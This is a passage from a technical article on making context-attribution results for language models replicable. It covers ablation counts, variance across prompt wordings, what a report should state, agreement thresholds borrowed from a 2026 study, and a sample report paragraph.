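For ten sources and σ = 1, this is 20 ablations per wording, which allows about 13 wordings and reduces the variance to about 0.10. However, 32 ablations per wording is a reasonable choice because the gain from using 20 is small, the approximation becomes less reliable as $n$ approaches $d$, and each extra wording requires the model to write another response. The best number of ablations per wording does not depend on the total number of ablations, so a researcher who can run twice as many should use twice as many wordings.

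### When averaging over wordings answers the wrong question

An average over wordings and responses does not explain one particular response, such as a false one. In the example, running all 256 ablations on the response under investigation estimates its score with a standard error of 0.13. The average over eight other wordings would typically miss that score by about 0.93, because it estimates the mean score across wordings and responses.

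A company that sends every request through one fixed template needs to estimate the average attribution score over responses to that template instead, so variation between wordings doesn't matter. Eight responses with 32 ablations each give that average a standard error of 0.29.

Averaging over wordings, like averaging over responses, can hide real differences. If a source scores 4 under half of the wordings and 0 under the other half, its average of 2 matches neither group, so the report should give the two groups separately. The average also applies only to wordings like those tested. Eight paraphrases written by a language model may vary less than the questions users type, in which case the formula will understate the uncertainty.

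*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that one attribution method produces different maps for different explanatory questions. If a model translates "black" as "noir", for example, the translated words before "noir" help to predict it, but they don't show which word of the original gave "noir" its meaning. Two studies that answer different questions can both be right, so a mismatch between them is not a failed replication.

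### What a report should state

The checklist by Sarpong and Commey covers much of what another researcher needs to replicate an attribution. Its ten items include the exact output being explained, the units scored, how the method represents missing input, and the sampling design. For methods that sample, Sarpong and Commey ask for the number of samples, the random seeds, variance estimates and, where feasible, evidence that the scores have converged. They also ask for at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. They offer the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard, and regard attribution for large language models as an open problem. A report on context attribution needs further details, which depend on what the replication will redraw.

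| To redraw | The report should state |
|---|---|
| Ablations | The full prompt, including the system prompt; the exact response; how the tool splits and removes text; the scale of the scores; the chance of keeping each source; the number of ablations; any penalty and rescaling |
| Responses | Temperature and other sampling settings; the number of responses; how the researcher chose which to explain |
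| Wordings | Every wording tried; who or what wrote them; whether each wording had its own response |
| Model | Name and version; provider or hardware; numerical precision; the date of each run |

Publishing the ablation vectors with their measured logits takes little space and lets others refit the surrogate, compute intervals, or try a different penalty without calling the model. The log-probability of the response given the full context is also worth publishing, because a replicator can measure it again before comparing scores. A clear mismatch would mean that the model, the prompt or the serving setup has changed.

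A report should also specify in advance how much agreement would count as success. Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *XU-RS*, set such thresholds for a related problem. Their method explains a classifier's uncertainty about multiple-choice medical questions by scoring each token of the prompt. The scores are averages over randomly sampled comparison prompts, so they vary between calculations. For Llama-2-7B, the researchers required the following agreement between repeated calculations on 20 questions.

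| Measure | Required value |
|---|---|
| Median rank correlation between sections of the prompt | at least 0.90 |
| Same answer option receives the most credit | at least 80% of comparisons |
| Average overlap of the top 20 tokens | at least 75% |
| Median difference in the sections' shares of the credit | at most 0.02 |

Scores based on one collection of 1,024 comparison prompts failed these checks, but the average over three collections passed. Some of the checks were easier to pass than they look, because they compared the average of all three collections with averages of two of them. Even if the scores were pure noise, these averages would correlate at about 0.82 because they share most of their data. Achara and colleagues acknowledge the overlap. They also repeated the full calculation with two new random seeds but the same comparison prompts.

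A separate test on four synthetic questions shows why rankings and scores need their own thresholds. Token rankings stayed nearly the same across sample sizes, with a median correlation of 0.995, but the underlying scores differed by about 16%, more than the 10% the researchers allowed.

Achara and colleagues describe their thresholds as operational choices for their own study. For context attribution, a margin based on the noise is easier to justify than a fixed number. If a single run has standard error $s$, two runs of the same design should differ by less than $2.8s$ about 95% of the time, provided that $s$ includes the variation from every step that the replication redraws.

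When a replication falls outside its margin, the researcher can adapt a procedure that Sarpong and Commey suggest for disagreements between methods. The researcher first checks that both runs explain the same output and score the same units, then that they remove text in the same way. Next, the researcher compares each run with a much larger one to see how much of the gap is sampling error. Only a gap that remains after these checks is evidence of a real difference.

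A report can give most of this in a few lines. For the original bridge page, it could read: "We scored 20 sentences by their effect on the logit of the exact response, 'The bridge opened in 1931.' We fitted the scores by least squares on 256 random ablations, keeping each sentence with probability 0.5. Sentence 7 scored 3.8 (95% interval 3.5 to 4.1) and sentence 12 scored 2.7 (2.4 to 3.0). We attach the prompt, settings, model version, date, ablation vectors and logits. We did not test other responses, wordings or model versions."
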